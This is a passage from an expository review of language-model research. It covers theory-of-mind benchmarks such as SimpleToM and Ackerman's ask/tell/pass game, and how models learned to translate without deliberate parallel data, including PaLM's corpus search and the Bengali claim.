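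Choosing the three moves equally often could be defended as sound play because no opponent can exploit it, but Riemer and colleagues argue that it wastes most rounds against an opponent who always plays rock.

Follow-up experiments suggest that the failure may not have much to do with theory of mind. Llama-3-70B, a later model, still had a regret of 0.24 when it was told the opponent's next move. Prompting it to maximise its reward reduced this to 0.15, and also deleting the payoff table reduced it to 0.10. A model that knows its opponent will play rock but doesn't play paper has trouble choosing a move or handling a long prompt, and either problem would hurt its play however well it understood other people. Predicting the opponent's moves also doesn't require attributing beliefs to it, because counting its past moves is enough.

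A model can also play well while predicting poorly. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against the fixed opponents, although it predicted their moves correctly just 63.7 percent of the time. Against opponents that reacted to earlier moves, its regret rose to 0.91. Good play in one version of a game therefore does not guarantee that a model can adapt in general, and prediction scores are a poor guide to how well it plays or adapts.

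### Mouldy crisps at the checkout

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) make the comparison for beliefs by asking three questions about the same two-sentence story. In one story, Mary takes a can of Pringles from a supermarket shelf and goes to pay for it, but the chips inside have gone mouldy. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report them. For the third, the model is told that she paid and must judge whether this was reasonable.

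The stories avoid words such as "sees", "notices" and "thinks", so a model has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden faults and colleagues with locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all accepted. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 21 models.

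| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 34 points lower on Mary's next action than on her awareness, and 58 points lower on the judgement. It also did worse on both the action and the judgement than o1-preview, which was almost a year older. The gap therefore remained in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. These results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still have it.

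A score of 10 percent on the judgement means that Llama-3.1-405B wrongly faulted nearly every innocent shopper. Three of the strongest models stayed below 30 percent with every wording of the question that Gu and colleagues tried. The models seem to have judged Mary by what they themselves had read about the can. Strachan and colleagues had suggested that language models might not have this difficulty setting aside their own knowledge.

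The awareness scores are less impressive than they seem, because Mary and her counterparts are unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would get 100 percent. The test has no true-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary has read a recall notice and the correct answers to all three questions change.

People answered questions about 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less from the first question to the third. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that the later questions are simply confusing.

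### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, March 2026) puts the model itself in the story and scores what it does. A model that predicts Mary's next action is still answering a question about someone else.

The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. A text describes the players putting objects into containers, moving them, and entering and leaving a room. Players outside the room can't see what happens inside. At the end, the model is told which player must name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. The model can first ask a player what a container holds, tell a player what it holds, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point and passing loses nothing, so the model should ask or tell only when somebody needs the information.

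In each of the four tasks, a model that always took the same action would get about half the answers right. Ackerman gave 26 scenarios, ten times each with different objects, to 28 models released since May 2024. Some models had to reply with an action at once, and others could write out their reasoning first. The table shows the average percentage of correct actions for seven of the more capable models when they replied at once. For the last column, the models read a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story.

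| Task | What the model must tell apart | Story | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | It saw the final contents (pass), or left while others stayed behind (ask B) | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Teammate Knowledge | B saw the final contents (pass), or has a false belief (tell B) | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| True vs False Belief | B has left but is still right (pass), or has left and is now wrong (tell B) | 64.3 | 97.4 |
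| Teammate vs Opponent | A teammate needs to ask or be told, or an opponent has to answer (pass or lie) | 60.9 | 76.6 |

Ten people also played and did well on all four tasks. Ackerman recruited them through online groups about AI alignment and doesn't claim they represent the general population. He uses their results only to confirm that the game is clear and playable.

Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task when they had to reply at once, while newer ones matched people at tracking what others know. His figures are more mixed. GPT-4o, an older model released in 2024, scored 90 percent on Teammate Knowledge. On True vs False Belief, the task closest to the classic test, GPT-5.2 scored 98.3 percent but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 60 percent.

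Most of the errors came from telling players things unnecessarily. In one scenario, B watches C put an orange in the bag and then leaves, and nobody touches the bag again. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, it spent half a point telling B about the orange. When it could reason first, it took into account that B had seen the orange go in, and passed. A tendency to be helpful doesn't explain why listing the players' beliefs nearly eliminated the error.

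Ackerman also used the same stories but asked the models what a teammate believed instead of asking them to act. Six models answered correctly 99.7 percent of the time when the teammate was mistaken. When acting, though, the models' typical mistake was to inform a teammate who was right, and he did not score the question on those stories. The two results therefore can't be compared directly to measure any gap between what the models say and what they do.

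Another control supports the view that the models were tracking the players' beliefs. For models that could do the two teammate tasks, adding irrelevant events had little effect on scores, but adding changes in who knew what lowered them. A search of four open training datasets, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, found few or no copies of the game's distinctive phrases. The models might still have been trained on similar games described in different words.

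### Not knowing what one has missed

No model did notably better than chance on the Self Knowledge task when it had to reply at once. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the player then leaves while the others stay. When answering at once, GPT-5 chose to pass, as if the apple must still be there. When it could reason in writing first, it wrote that somebody could have moved the apple, and asked B. With reasoning, some recent models reached the human level on this task, and the best were nearly perfect on all four tasks.

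The scoring makes the immediate failures harder to interpret. Asking B loses half a point but secures a full one, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing gains p on average, where p is the probability that the apple is still in the box, so a player should pass if p is above 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 made roughly this calculation in one of its "wrong" answers. But the payoffs can't fully explain the failures, because the six models averaged only 61.5 percent when Ackerman simply asked whether the model knew for certain what the container held.

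So the models did poorly on Self Knowledge both in what they said and in how they acted. They may be following a convention of ordinary stories, that if the narrator doesn't mention an important event, it didn't happen, even though the game's rules explicitly suspend that convention for a player outside the room. Ackerman cites research that found an analogous ability only in children over five, which suggests that people also learn to recognise their own ignorance relatively late. He also found that models succeeded more often when they reasoned in terms of "I" rather than "you", though heavy use of "I" was associated with insisting that they knew the answer.

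Some scenarios reward lying. If an opponent has to answer and already believes the truth, the model can give up half a point to mislead them and perhaps save its team from conceding a full point. If the opponent is already wrong, the model should say nothing. This requires planning around what another player knows, and models that could reason first did much better. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may be due to character training. A low score in these scenarios can therefore reflect reluctance to lie as well as failure to reason about what the opponent believes.

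### Beliefs that change during a conversation

Acting well towards someone over time also means remembering what they used to think. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests this with questions about conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. For example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes he can do so on the day. Ben, the manager, then tells him that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The model must choose one of four answers to a question about what Alex believed before the change, what he believes now, or when his belief changed.

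Averaged over six models, accuracy was 63.9 percent for the current belief and 27.7 percent for the earlier one, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In 67.5 percent of cases, the models identified when the belief changed, so they hadn't generally missed the change. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 12.1 percent on earlier beliefs, well below chance, which suggests that it favoured a wrong option, probably the newer belief. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the general pattern as a bias towards recent information.

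They compare this to human memory, in which new information interferes with old. The comparison is loose, because the model can still read the whole conversation and the study had no human group. The six models are also small or old by the standards of 2026. Even so, the weakness would matter for an assistant that has to explain to Alex why his original plan failed.

### No grasp of belief, or one that goes unused

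If a model says that Mary doesn't know about the mould but then predicts that she will report it, the model may have found the first answer by a shortcut, with no real grasp of belief. Or it may be able to work out what Mary knows but do so only when the question mentions her knowledge.

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the second reading. When they put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, GPT-4o's score for predicting the next action rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9. Unlike the sentences that Pi and colleagues added to the transparent-container stories, this reminder contained nothing the model hadn't produced itself, although it hinted at what was relevant.

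A general instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score only to 62.8 percent. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o's response discussed the danger at length and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, but did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. Telling the model to consider what each person was aware of raised its score to 87.4 percent, so most of its errors came from not considering awareness without being told to.

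The judgements fit this reading less well. Even when the prompt included the model's own statement that the character didn't know, Llama-3.1-405B called the behaviour reasonable only 25.8 percent of the time and GPT-4o 42.2 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama and GPT-4o had the relevant belief available but often didn't use it to excuse the character. Adding the instruction about awareness to this reminder brought all three models above 90 percent, but the combined prompt supplied a good part of the reasoning.

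Six of Ackerman's seven weakest models had a different problem. They didn't consistently improve when given a list of everyone's beliefs, so they couldn't reliably turn beliefs into actions even when they didn't have to infer them. A wrong action can therefore come from failing to infer a belief, failing to use it, or poor strategy.

People sometimes fail to use what they know about others, too. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes between inferring what someone else sees, storing it and using it. In one laboratory task he discusses, people often made errors involving objects that the person directing them could not see. Such errors are weak evidence that someone lacks the concept of another point of view, and the same caution should apply to a model that improves after a reminder. But people did well on the stories about Mary without a reminder.

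## How well models translate without deliberate translation data

It is debatable whether a correct answer about Mary and her mouldy crisps shows any grasp of what Mary believes, but a good German version of a paragraph is a translation however the model produced it. The dispute about translation is mostly over what was in the model's training data. The most useful scores for settling it are from 2019 to 2022, when several developers trained large models without deliberately adding translations.

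### GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019) presented GPT-2, which had very little French to learn from. The developers had collected millions of web pages and filtered out those that weren't in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly as much text as fifteen novels, and some of it appeared next to an English translation. Earlier projects that learned to translate from single-language text had typically used about 500 times as much French.

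GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French news into English, which surprised its developers, but the best system of the time that had learned without sentence pairs scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than a method that replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent.

A year later OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model. This time OpenAI did not remove text in other languages, which made up about 7 percent of the words in the training text. Brown and colleagues reported GPT-3's BLEU scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The last column of the table gives the best published result they knew of for a system trained on sentence pairs.

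| Direction | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

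GPT-3 seems to translate French and German into English better than the dedicated systems, but Brown and colleagues doubted that the two scores it was compared with were the best such systems could achieve.

A single example in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's score for translating Romanian into English. One example is too little to teach a model Romanian, so GPT-3 must already have been able to translate it, and the example mainly made clear what the user wanted.

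### How a prompt sets up the task

The prompt for a base model has to be a text that a translation would naturally continue. Radford and colleagues wrote English sentences and their French versions with an equals sign in between. A prompt in that format might be:

```
The dog is asleep. = Le chien dort.
Where is the station? = Où est la gare ?
The book is in the box. =
```

Both completed lines switch to French after the equals sign, so French tokens become likely at the end of the third. "Le" should be among the most likely because the French word for "book" is masculine. The program adds "Le" to the text and runs the model again, and "livre" should now be likely. The program repeats this until the sentence is complete. The examples indicate only the language, the format and where to stop. Neither contains the words for "book" or "box", so the model has to supply "livre" and "boîte" from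 its training.

*Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2022) used a similar layout for Google's PaLM, starting each line with the name of its language. Translations improved with more examples, but not by much after the fifth. With several examples, the layout made little difference. Wording matters more when the prompt has no examples. Rewording such a prompt in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) raised PaLM's score for translation out of English by 14 chrF points.

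The quality of the examples mattered more than their subject. Vilar and colleagues searched tens of millions of sentence pairs, most of them crawled from the web, for the ones closest in meaning to the sentence they wanted to translate. Examples picked at random from a small, clean collection worked better. In one case, the search returned sentences on the right subject that all had the wrong translations attached, and PaLM continued that pattern by producing a made-up translation.

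### PaLM and the professional translators

PaLM had 540 billion parameters. Its training text was 78 percent English, 3.5 percent German, 3.3 percent French and 0.4 percent Chinese. Google had not deliberately included any translations, although researchers later found some in the training text.

The first report on PaLM suggested that it could rival dedicated translation systems on older tests. Vilar and colleagues checked this with news texts from 2021 and hired professional translators to mark the errors for German and Chinese. Each major error added five penalty points, most minor errors added one, and a minor punctuation error added 0.1. The table shows average penalties per sentence, so lower is better. PaLM's results use the best set of examples for each translation direction.

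| Direction | Best system in the 2021 competition | Google Translate | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.18 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| German to English | 1.31 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| English to Chinese | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| Chinese to English | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.60 |

PaLM, which was not deliberately trained to translate, matched Google Translate out of English and did somewhat worse into English. It did worse than the best dedicated system in every case.

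BLEU scores did not match the translators' judgments. From English into German, PaLM scored 32.8 and Google Translate 39.8, yet the translators rated them equally good. PaLM translated less literally, which lowers BLEU scores. Better examples reduced PaLM's penalty from 1.90 to 1.58 but left its BLEU score unchanged.

PaLM's sentences read about as fluently as those of the dedicated systems, but PaLM left things out more often. The translators counted 109 major omissions in its Chinese-to-English translations, compared with 42 for the best competing system. A model trained to produce plausible text might well make this kind of mistake, because a sentence with a missing clause can still be good English.

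### Why English comes out best

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were clearly better at translating into English than out of it, at least when given examples. This is probably because writing a language takes more knowledge than reading it, and these models were trained on far more English than any other language. For example, a model can often ignore adjective endings when reading German, but it has to get them all right when writing it. Brown and colleagues suspected that Romanian may also have suffered from the rules for splitting text into tokens, which OpenAI had designed for GPT-2 and its almost entirely English training data.

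The evidence from PaLM is more mixed. On BLEURT, a neural score that works much like COMET, PaLM trailed the best system by 1.0 points from German into English and by 2.1 from English into German. In the human ratings, the gap for German was slightly smaller when translating out of English, but the gap for Chinese was larger in that direction. Different translators rated each direction, so differences of this size may not mean much.

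Some of the advantage on older tests could also come from test sentences in the training data. Vilar and colleagues searched PaLM's training text for 15-token passages that matched the reference translations. In the 2014 French–English test, which OpenAI had also used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, they found matches for about 31 percent of the English references but only 6 percent of the French ones. For the 2021 tests, the figure was about 2 percent or less in every translation direction, so those results are more trustworthy.

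The models also tend to translate French and German, which they had read most of, better than languages with little text online. This doesn't help much in deciding how they learned to translate, because a language with a lot of text on the web usually has a lot of translated text there too. Translation quality would rise with the amount of text online whether models learned from bilingual pages or from single-language ones.

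### Kalamang from a grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, a language they could hardly have learned from the web. Fewer than 200 people speak it, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and almost none of it is online. But the linguist Eline Visser had written a grammar of it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, the researchers put passages from her book into the prompt, along with entries from a word list and some translated sentences.

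The models' best results were 44.7 chrF from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0, so the models were closer to the person when translating into English.

Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether the models had learned Kalamang by reading the book's rules and applying them, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025). They separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the sentences. The same was true of Nepali and Guarani, two languages that the models had seen a little of in training. A conventional translation model trained on translated sentences did about as well as the language model with the book. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as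 labelling the function of each part of a word.

The parallel data were in the prompt, so this was not translation without parallel data. In the French example above, two sentence pairs were enough because the model had already learned French in training. For Kalamang, the pairs also had to supply the vocabulary and sentence patterns. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the pairs would have to be included again in the next prompt.

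The Kalamang studies suggest that a model's ability to translate French is unlikely to come mainly from the grammar lessons in web text, because grammar explanations contribute so little even when they are in the prompt. The studies can't show where the ability does come from, though, and a model might learn more from thousands of lessons during training than from one prompt.

### Current models

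The best-known comparison of translation systems takes place each year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, half of which had a human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues chose harder texts than in earlier years because the old ones no longer separated the best systems.

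Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, summarises the results of the human evaluation in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most wins, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task, a reversal of the situation three years earlier.

The conference organisers again used human evaluation in 2026, according to Machine Translate's programme, *WMT26*. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) instead used a language model to find errors in the competing translations. GPT-5.5 and two systems called Wayfinder and Lumen consistently ranked near the top, and small open models of 9 to 20 billion parameters near the bottom. The researchers did not have the human ratings to check these rankings against, and they acknowledge that the model they used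 as a judge may be too lenient towards translations that stay close to the structure of the original.

The best models have little left to gain on standard tests in major languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Berard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes a widely used 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the top systems, but reports that the 2026 test was much harder.

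Models still translate languages with little online text less well, but the gap seems to be narrowing. Balashov cites a comparison in which GPT-4 beat NLLB, Meta's dedicated model for about 200 languages, in about 40 percent of translation directions but lost to Google Translate on many of the smaller languages. In August 2026 the language-services company RWS announced a test of 70 models in 30 languages, including Kinyarwanda, Basque and Fijian. RWS's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) reports that translation quality for languages with few resources had roughly doubled, but that substantial gaps remained in the hardest ones.

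That figure comes from a press release. RWS had each model translate English sentences into another language and back, and a model can do well on this test even if the intermediate text is clumsy, as long as it can translate its own clumsy wording back correctly. GPT-5.5 came first in translation but did worse than chance at telling correct Fijian sentences from incorrect ones, which leaves some doubt about the quality of its intermediate Fijian translations.

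### Models that developers trained on translations

The high translation scores of recent models are weak evidence of what next-token prediction achieves by itself, because many developers now deliberately add translations to the training data. The table lists some models whose developers have said they do this.

| Model | Developer | Translations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (2023) | Google | Sentence pairs for hundreds of languages, during pretraining |
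| ALMA (2023) | Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft | A small set of high-quality pairs, after further training on single-language text |
| Tower (2024) | Unbabel and academic partners | Sentence pairs in further pretraining of Meta's Llama 2, then translation instructions |
| EuroLLM (2024) | A group of European universities and companies | Sentence pairs during pretraining |
| SalamandraTA (2025) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Sentence pairs in further pretraining, then translation instructions |

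"Without parallel data" no longer describes any of these models, even loosely. The original PaLM is a better test case than its successor, although the successor translates better. Wayfinder and Lumen aren't good test cases either, because Machine Translate lists Wayfinder as an ensemble that checks its own output and Lumen as a model specialised for translation.

Even a general-purpose model may be tested as one part of a larger procedure. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write a series of candidate translations and then compare them in pairs to choose a winner, so the resulting score measures selection as well as translation.

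The question has no public answer for the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose little about their training data. Google in particular had an obvious reason to keep using sentence pairs after PaLM 2. Balashov adds that models may have been trained on public collections of translations from the web, such as United Nations proceedings, and may also have learned from their own users' translation requests. We can't tell from GPT-5.5's scores whether it learned mostly from incidental bilingual text or from millions of sentence pairs that OpenAI supplied.

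Deliberate training on sentence pairs can weaken skills a model already has. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, trained models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on sentence pairs. Their general translation quality rose, but they got worse at adjusting the level of formality and at picking up specialised language from examples in the prompt. The decline began with as few as 18,000 pairs. Adding single-language text preserved more of these skills and produced better translations overall than the pairs alone. Pretraining had evidently given the models some skills useful for translation that the sentence pairs did not teach.

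## What the training text contains

PaLM's training text contains 780 billion tokens. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched it for translations included unintentionally. Outsiders can't repeat the search because Google, where Cherry and Foster worked, has not released the text.

### Searching 780 billion tokens

Social media conversations make up half of the corpus, web pages 27 percent and books 13 percent. The rest is source code, Wikipedia and news. PaLM processed the text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, so a block might hold several short documents or part of a long one. Briakou and colleagues split the blocks at document boundaries and searched each piece, which they call an instance. If a block ended between a French sentence and its English translation, PaLM did not process the two together, and the search did not count them as a pair.

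The researchers first looked for instances that contained two languages, using a program that labelled each token with its language. An instance counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row from one of 44 other languages. The English run had to be longer because the program tended to label too much text as English. About 1.4 percent of instances met these conditions.

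Text in two languages need not contain a translation, so the researchers read 100 of the English–French instances to see what was in them.

| Content of the instance | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Translations | 20 |
| Related content, such as a summary or paraphrase in the other language | 20 |
| Unrelated texts on the same page | 24 |
| Names, titles or references in the other language | 21 |
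| Code-switching within a conversation | 10 |
| Wrongly identified languages | 5 |

The translations included a mathematics abstract in English and then in French. The unrelated texts included a French biography of Picasso followed directly by an English blog post. In one of the conversations, a player asked in French for help on a gaming forum and got an answer in English.

To count translations across the whole corpus, the researchers split each bilingual instance into sentences and ran them through LaBSE, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar embeddings whatever their language. The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings u and v are is the cosine distance:

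distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For every sentence in an instance's less frequent language, the program found the closest sentence in the other language and counted the two as a translation if their distance was below 0.6. It then removed suspicious pairs, such as those where one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

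To check whether a threshold of 0.6 was too lenient, the researchers trained a dedicated French-to-English system on the 3.3 million French pairs they had extracted at that setting. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a WMT competition. Raising the threshold to 0.9 produced 9.1 million pairs, but the system trained on them scored only 33.7. Most of the pairs accepted at 0.6 must therefore have been usable translations.

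About 0.34 percent of instances contained at least one translated pair. Briakou and colleagues put the total at over 30 million pairs, although their counts for the 44 languages add up to about 28 million. French, German, Spanish and Italian account for more than 70 percent of the pairs, while Gujarati has 5,333. About a quarter of the text in instances with a translation came from books, which the researchers had assumed were in English.

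These counts are probably too low. The search could not detect translations of anything shorter than a sentence, so it missed dictionary entries and vocabulary lists with "dog" next to "chien". This omission could matter a good deal, because a model that learned its vocabulary from such lists might need few translated sentences. The search also excluded pairs without English, such as French and German. For some languages, the counts could instead be too high, since the researchers checked only French by hand and expected their tools to be less reliable for languages with little text online.

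### Whether more pairs mean better translation

The search confirmed that languages with more text in the corpus also had more translations. Across languages, the number of single-language instances correlated with the number of bilingual instances at 0.94, and about as strongly with the number of instances containing a translated pair.

The correlation allows for exceptions. The five languages below have similar amounts of single-language text but very different numbers of translation pairs. PaLM's BLEU scores for translating them into English, with five examples in the prompt, can be compared across languages because all the tests use the same English sentences as references.

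| Language | Single-language instances | Translated pairs | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 9.3 million | 738,000 | 46.8 |
| Korean | 8.8 million | 519,000 | 31.7 |
| Vietnamese | 8.6 million | 269,000 | 39.5 |
| Persian | 8.1 million | 80,000 | 39.3 |
| Serbian | 8.1 million | 49,000 | 46.5 |

Indonesian has 15 times as many pairs as Serbian but almost the same score, and Korean has ten times as many as Serbian but scores much lower. This counts against the simplest exposure explanation, that translation quality depends on the number of pairs for each language. Korean may be harder to translate into English because its grammar is so different. Serbian may benefit from related languages in the corpus, such as Russian and Bulgarian, but if so, PaLM was applying what it had learned from one language to another. Five languages are too few to settle the question, particularly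 if the search missed more pairs in some languages than in others.

### Prompts taken from the corpus

Some of the translations had labels in front of them, and the researchers tried these labels as prompts. The usual prompt for translating into French ends with "French:", but the corpus also contained the label "Français:". Using labels in the target language raised the score from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF, the 14-point gain mentioned earlier.

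Most of the improvement came from getting PaLM to write in the right language, which it did 69 percent of the time with the English labels and 97 percent with the native ones. Its Russian score rose from 32.4 to 55.3 as the share of answers in Russian rose from 58 percent to nearly 100. Indonesian was an exception. Its score fell from 58.9 to 27.3 because PaLM wrote in Indonesian much less often.

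The experiment shows that earlier tests had underestimated what PaLM could do without examples. It is only weak evidence that PaLM learned to translate from the labelled passages, because even a model that has never seen a translation is likely to write French after the label "Français:".

### Removing the translations

The most direct test of the exposure explanation is to remove the translations and train again. Briakou and colleagues did this with two small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the full training mixture, 84.4 percent of the text was English, 14.1 percent was in other languages, 1.0 percent was bilingual without translations, and 0.5 percent came from instances with translations. The researchers removed these types one after another, starting with the translations, and each time added text of a remaining type to keep the total the same.

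The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Training text | 1B, no examples | 1B, five examples | 8B, no examples | 8B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| All bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | – | 17.3 | – |

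Half a percent of the training text accounted for more than half of the smaller model's score without examples. When this text was removed, the larger model lost only 1.8 points without examples and 3.0 with five. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak or sparse signals, such as similar words in related languages.

The last row has gaps because the published five-example scores for the English-only models are identical, in every language, to those for the models without bilingual text. This is almost certainly a copying error.

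The experiment can't show whether the 8-billion-parameter model learned to translate largely without translations or learned more from the translations that the search had missed. No one retrained the full PaLM, which is more than 60 times larger, so extending the trend to it is a guess. Later studies have used other ways to compare models trained with and without bilingual text.

The English-only model's 17.3 is surprising because the model should have had almost no French to learn from. But its ability was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet. It scored 24.6 on Portuguese, no worse than with the full mixture, but 7.4 on Russian and 0.6 on Arabic. Surface cues would produce this divide, since many Portuguese words look like English ones. The other possibility is that the training text wasn't entirely English.

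### Foreign text in English corpora

Filtering billions of web pages for English inevitably leaves some text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran an automatic language classifier on each line of six collections used to train English models. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. This was less than 1 percent of the text in each case, but 406 million tokens is still a large amount of training text. Collections taken from the web had the largest shares, even one that its creators had filtered for English.

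The researchers then read 200 of the lines classified as foreign in each collection. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, two of the 200 lines contained both an English text and its translation. One line gave the Japanese word for "college", its pronunciation and its English meaning, which is the sort of entry that the search of PaLM's corpus would miss. In C4, a much larger web collection, four of the 200 lines contained both a text and its translation. Because the researchers read single lines, they must also have missed translations that began on the next line.

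Blevins and Zettlemoyer next tested whether the leftover non-English text affected performance in other languages, using three earlier models presented as English-only: BERT, RoBERTa and T5. One task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in about 50 languages. RoBERTa's accuracy in a language correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 with the amount of that language in its training text, and much more weakly with the language's similarity to English. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and almost absent for T5. The researchers attribute this partly to those two models' vocabularies, which replace many characters from other alphabets with a placeholder.

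Labelling nouns takes much less ability than translating, so these results are stronger evidence that the models saw other languages than that they saw translations. They also cast doubt on describing any large corpus as "English only". Blevins and Zettlemoyer note that the obvious next experiment would be to retrain the models on verified English text, but automatic filters are unreliable and nobody can check that much text by hand.

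### The Bengali claim

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* gave a large audience the impression that a Google system had learned a language by itself. The narrator said that one Google program had adapted on its own to prompts in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting the program could "translate all of Bengali" (transcript, CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, 2023).

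CBS News didn't name the program, but BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, which was then the basis of Google's chatbot Bard. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training data. The Daily Beast put the amount at roughly 194 million tokens, which is about the same share. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. According to AIwire (2023), Mitchell also suspected that Google did not understand how the system worked and had an incentive not to find out.

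A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or to answer questions. This claim is much weaker than the one made on television, and it is accurate if "trained" means trained on purpose.

Google's chief executive had made a stronger claim in a keynote speech the year before, saying that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" (Pichai, 2022). The search of PaLM's corpus, presented at a conference in July 2023, found 43,046 such pairs in 16,138 instances. Nobody checked the Bengali pairs by hand, but nearly all of them would have to be misidentified for Pichai to be even approximately right. His demonstration also began with two sample questions in Bengali, each answered in both Bengali and English,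 so the prompt itself contained some parallel text.

The claim that PaLM had no translation pairs is false, but the pairs it had don't fully explain how well it translated Bengali. Dedicated systems learn from millions of pairs, whereas PaLM reached 35.4 BLEU from Bengali into English after seeing perhaps 43,000. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on much less text in the same proportions, scored 5.8 with five examples, and 2.8 after the researchers removed the translations. So the pairs probably helped, but PaLM must also have drawn on its 194 million tokens of Bengali or on what it had learned from other languages.

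### False-belief stories in the training text

Stories that test theory of mind are certainly online, often with the answers. The best known is the Sally–Anne test, which has the same plot as the story of John, Mary and the book, with a marble in place of the book. An appendix to *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both produced test items that closely matched the original when researchers prompted them with this scenario.

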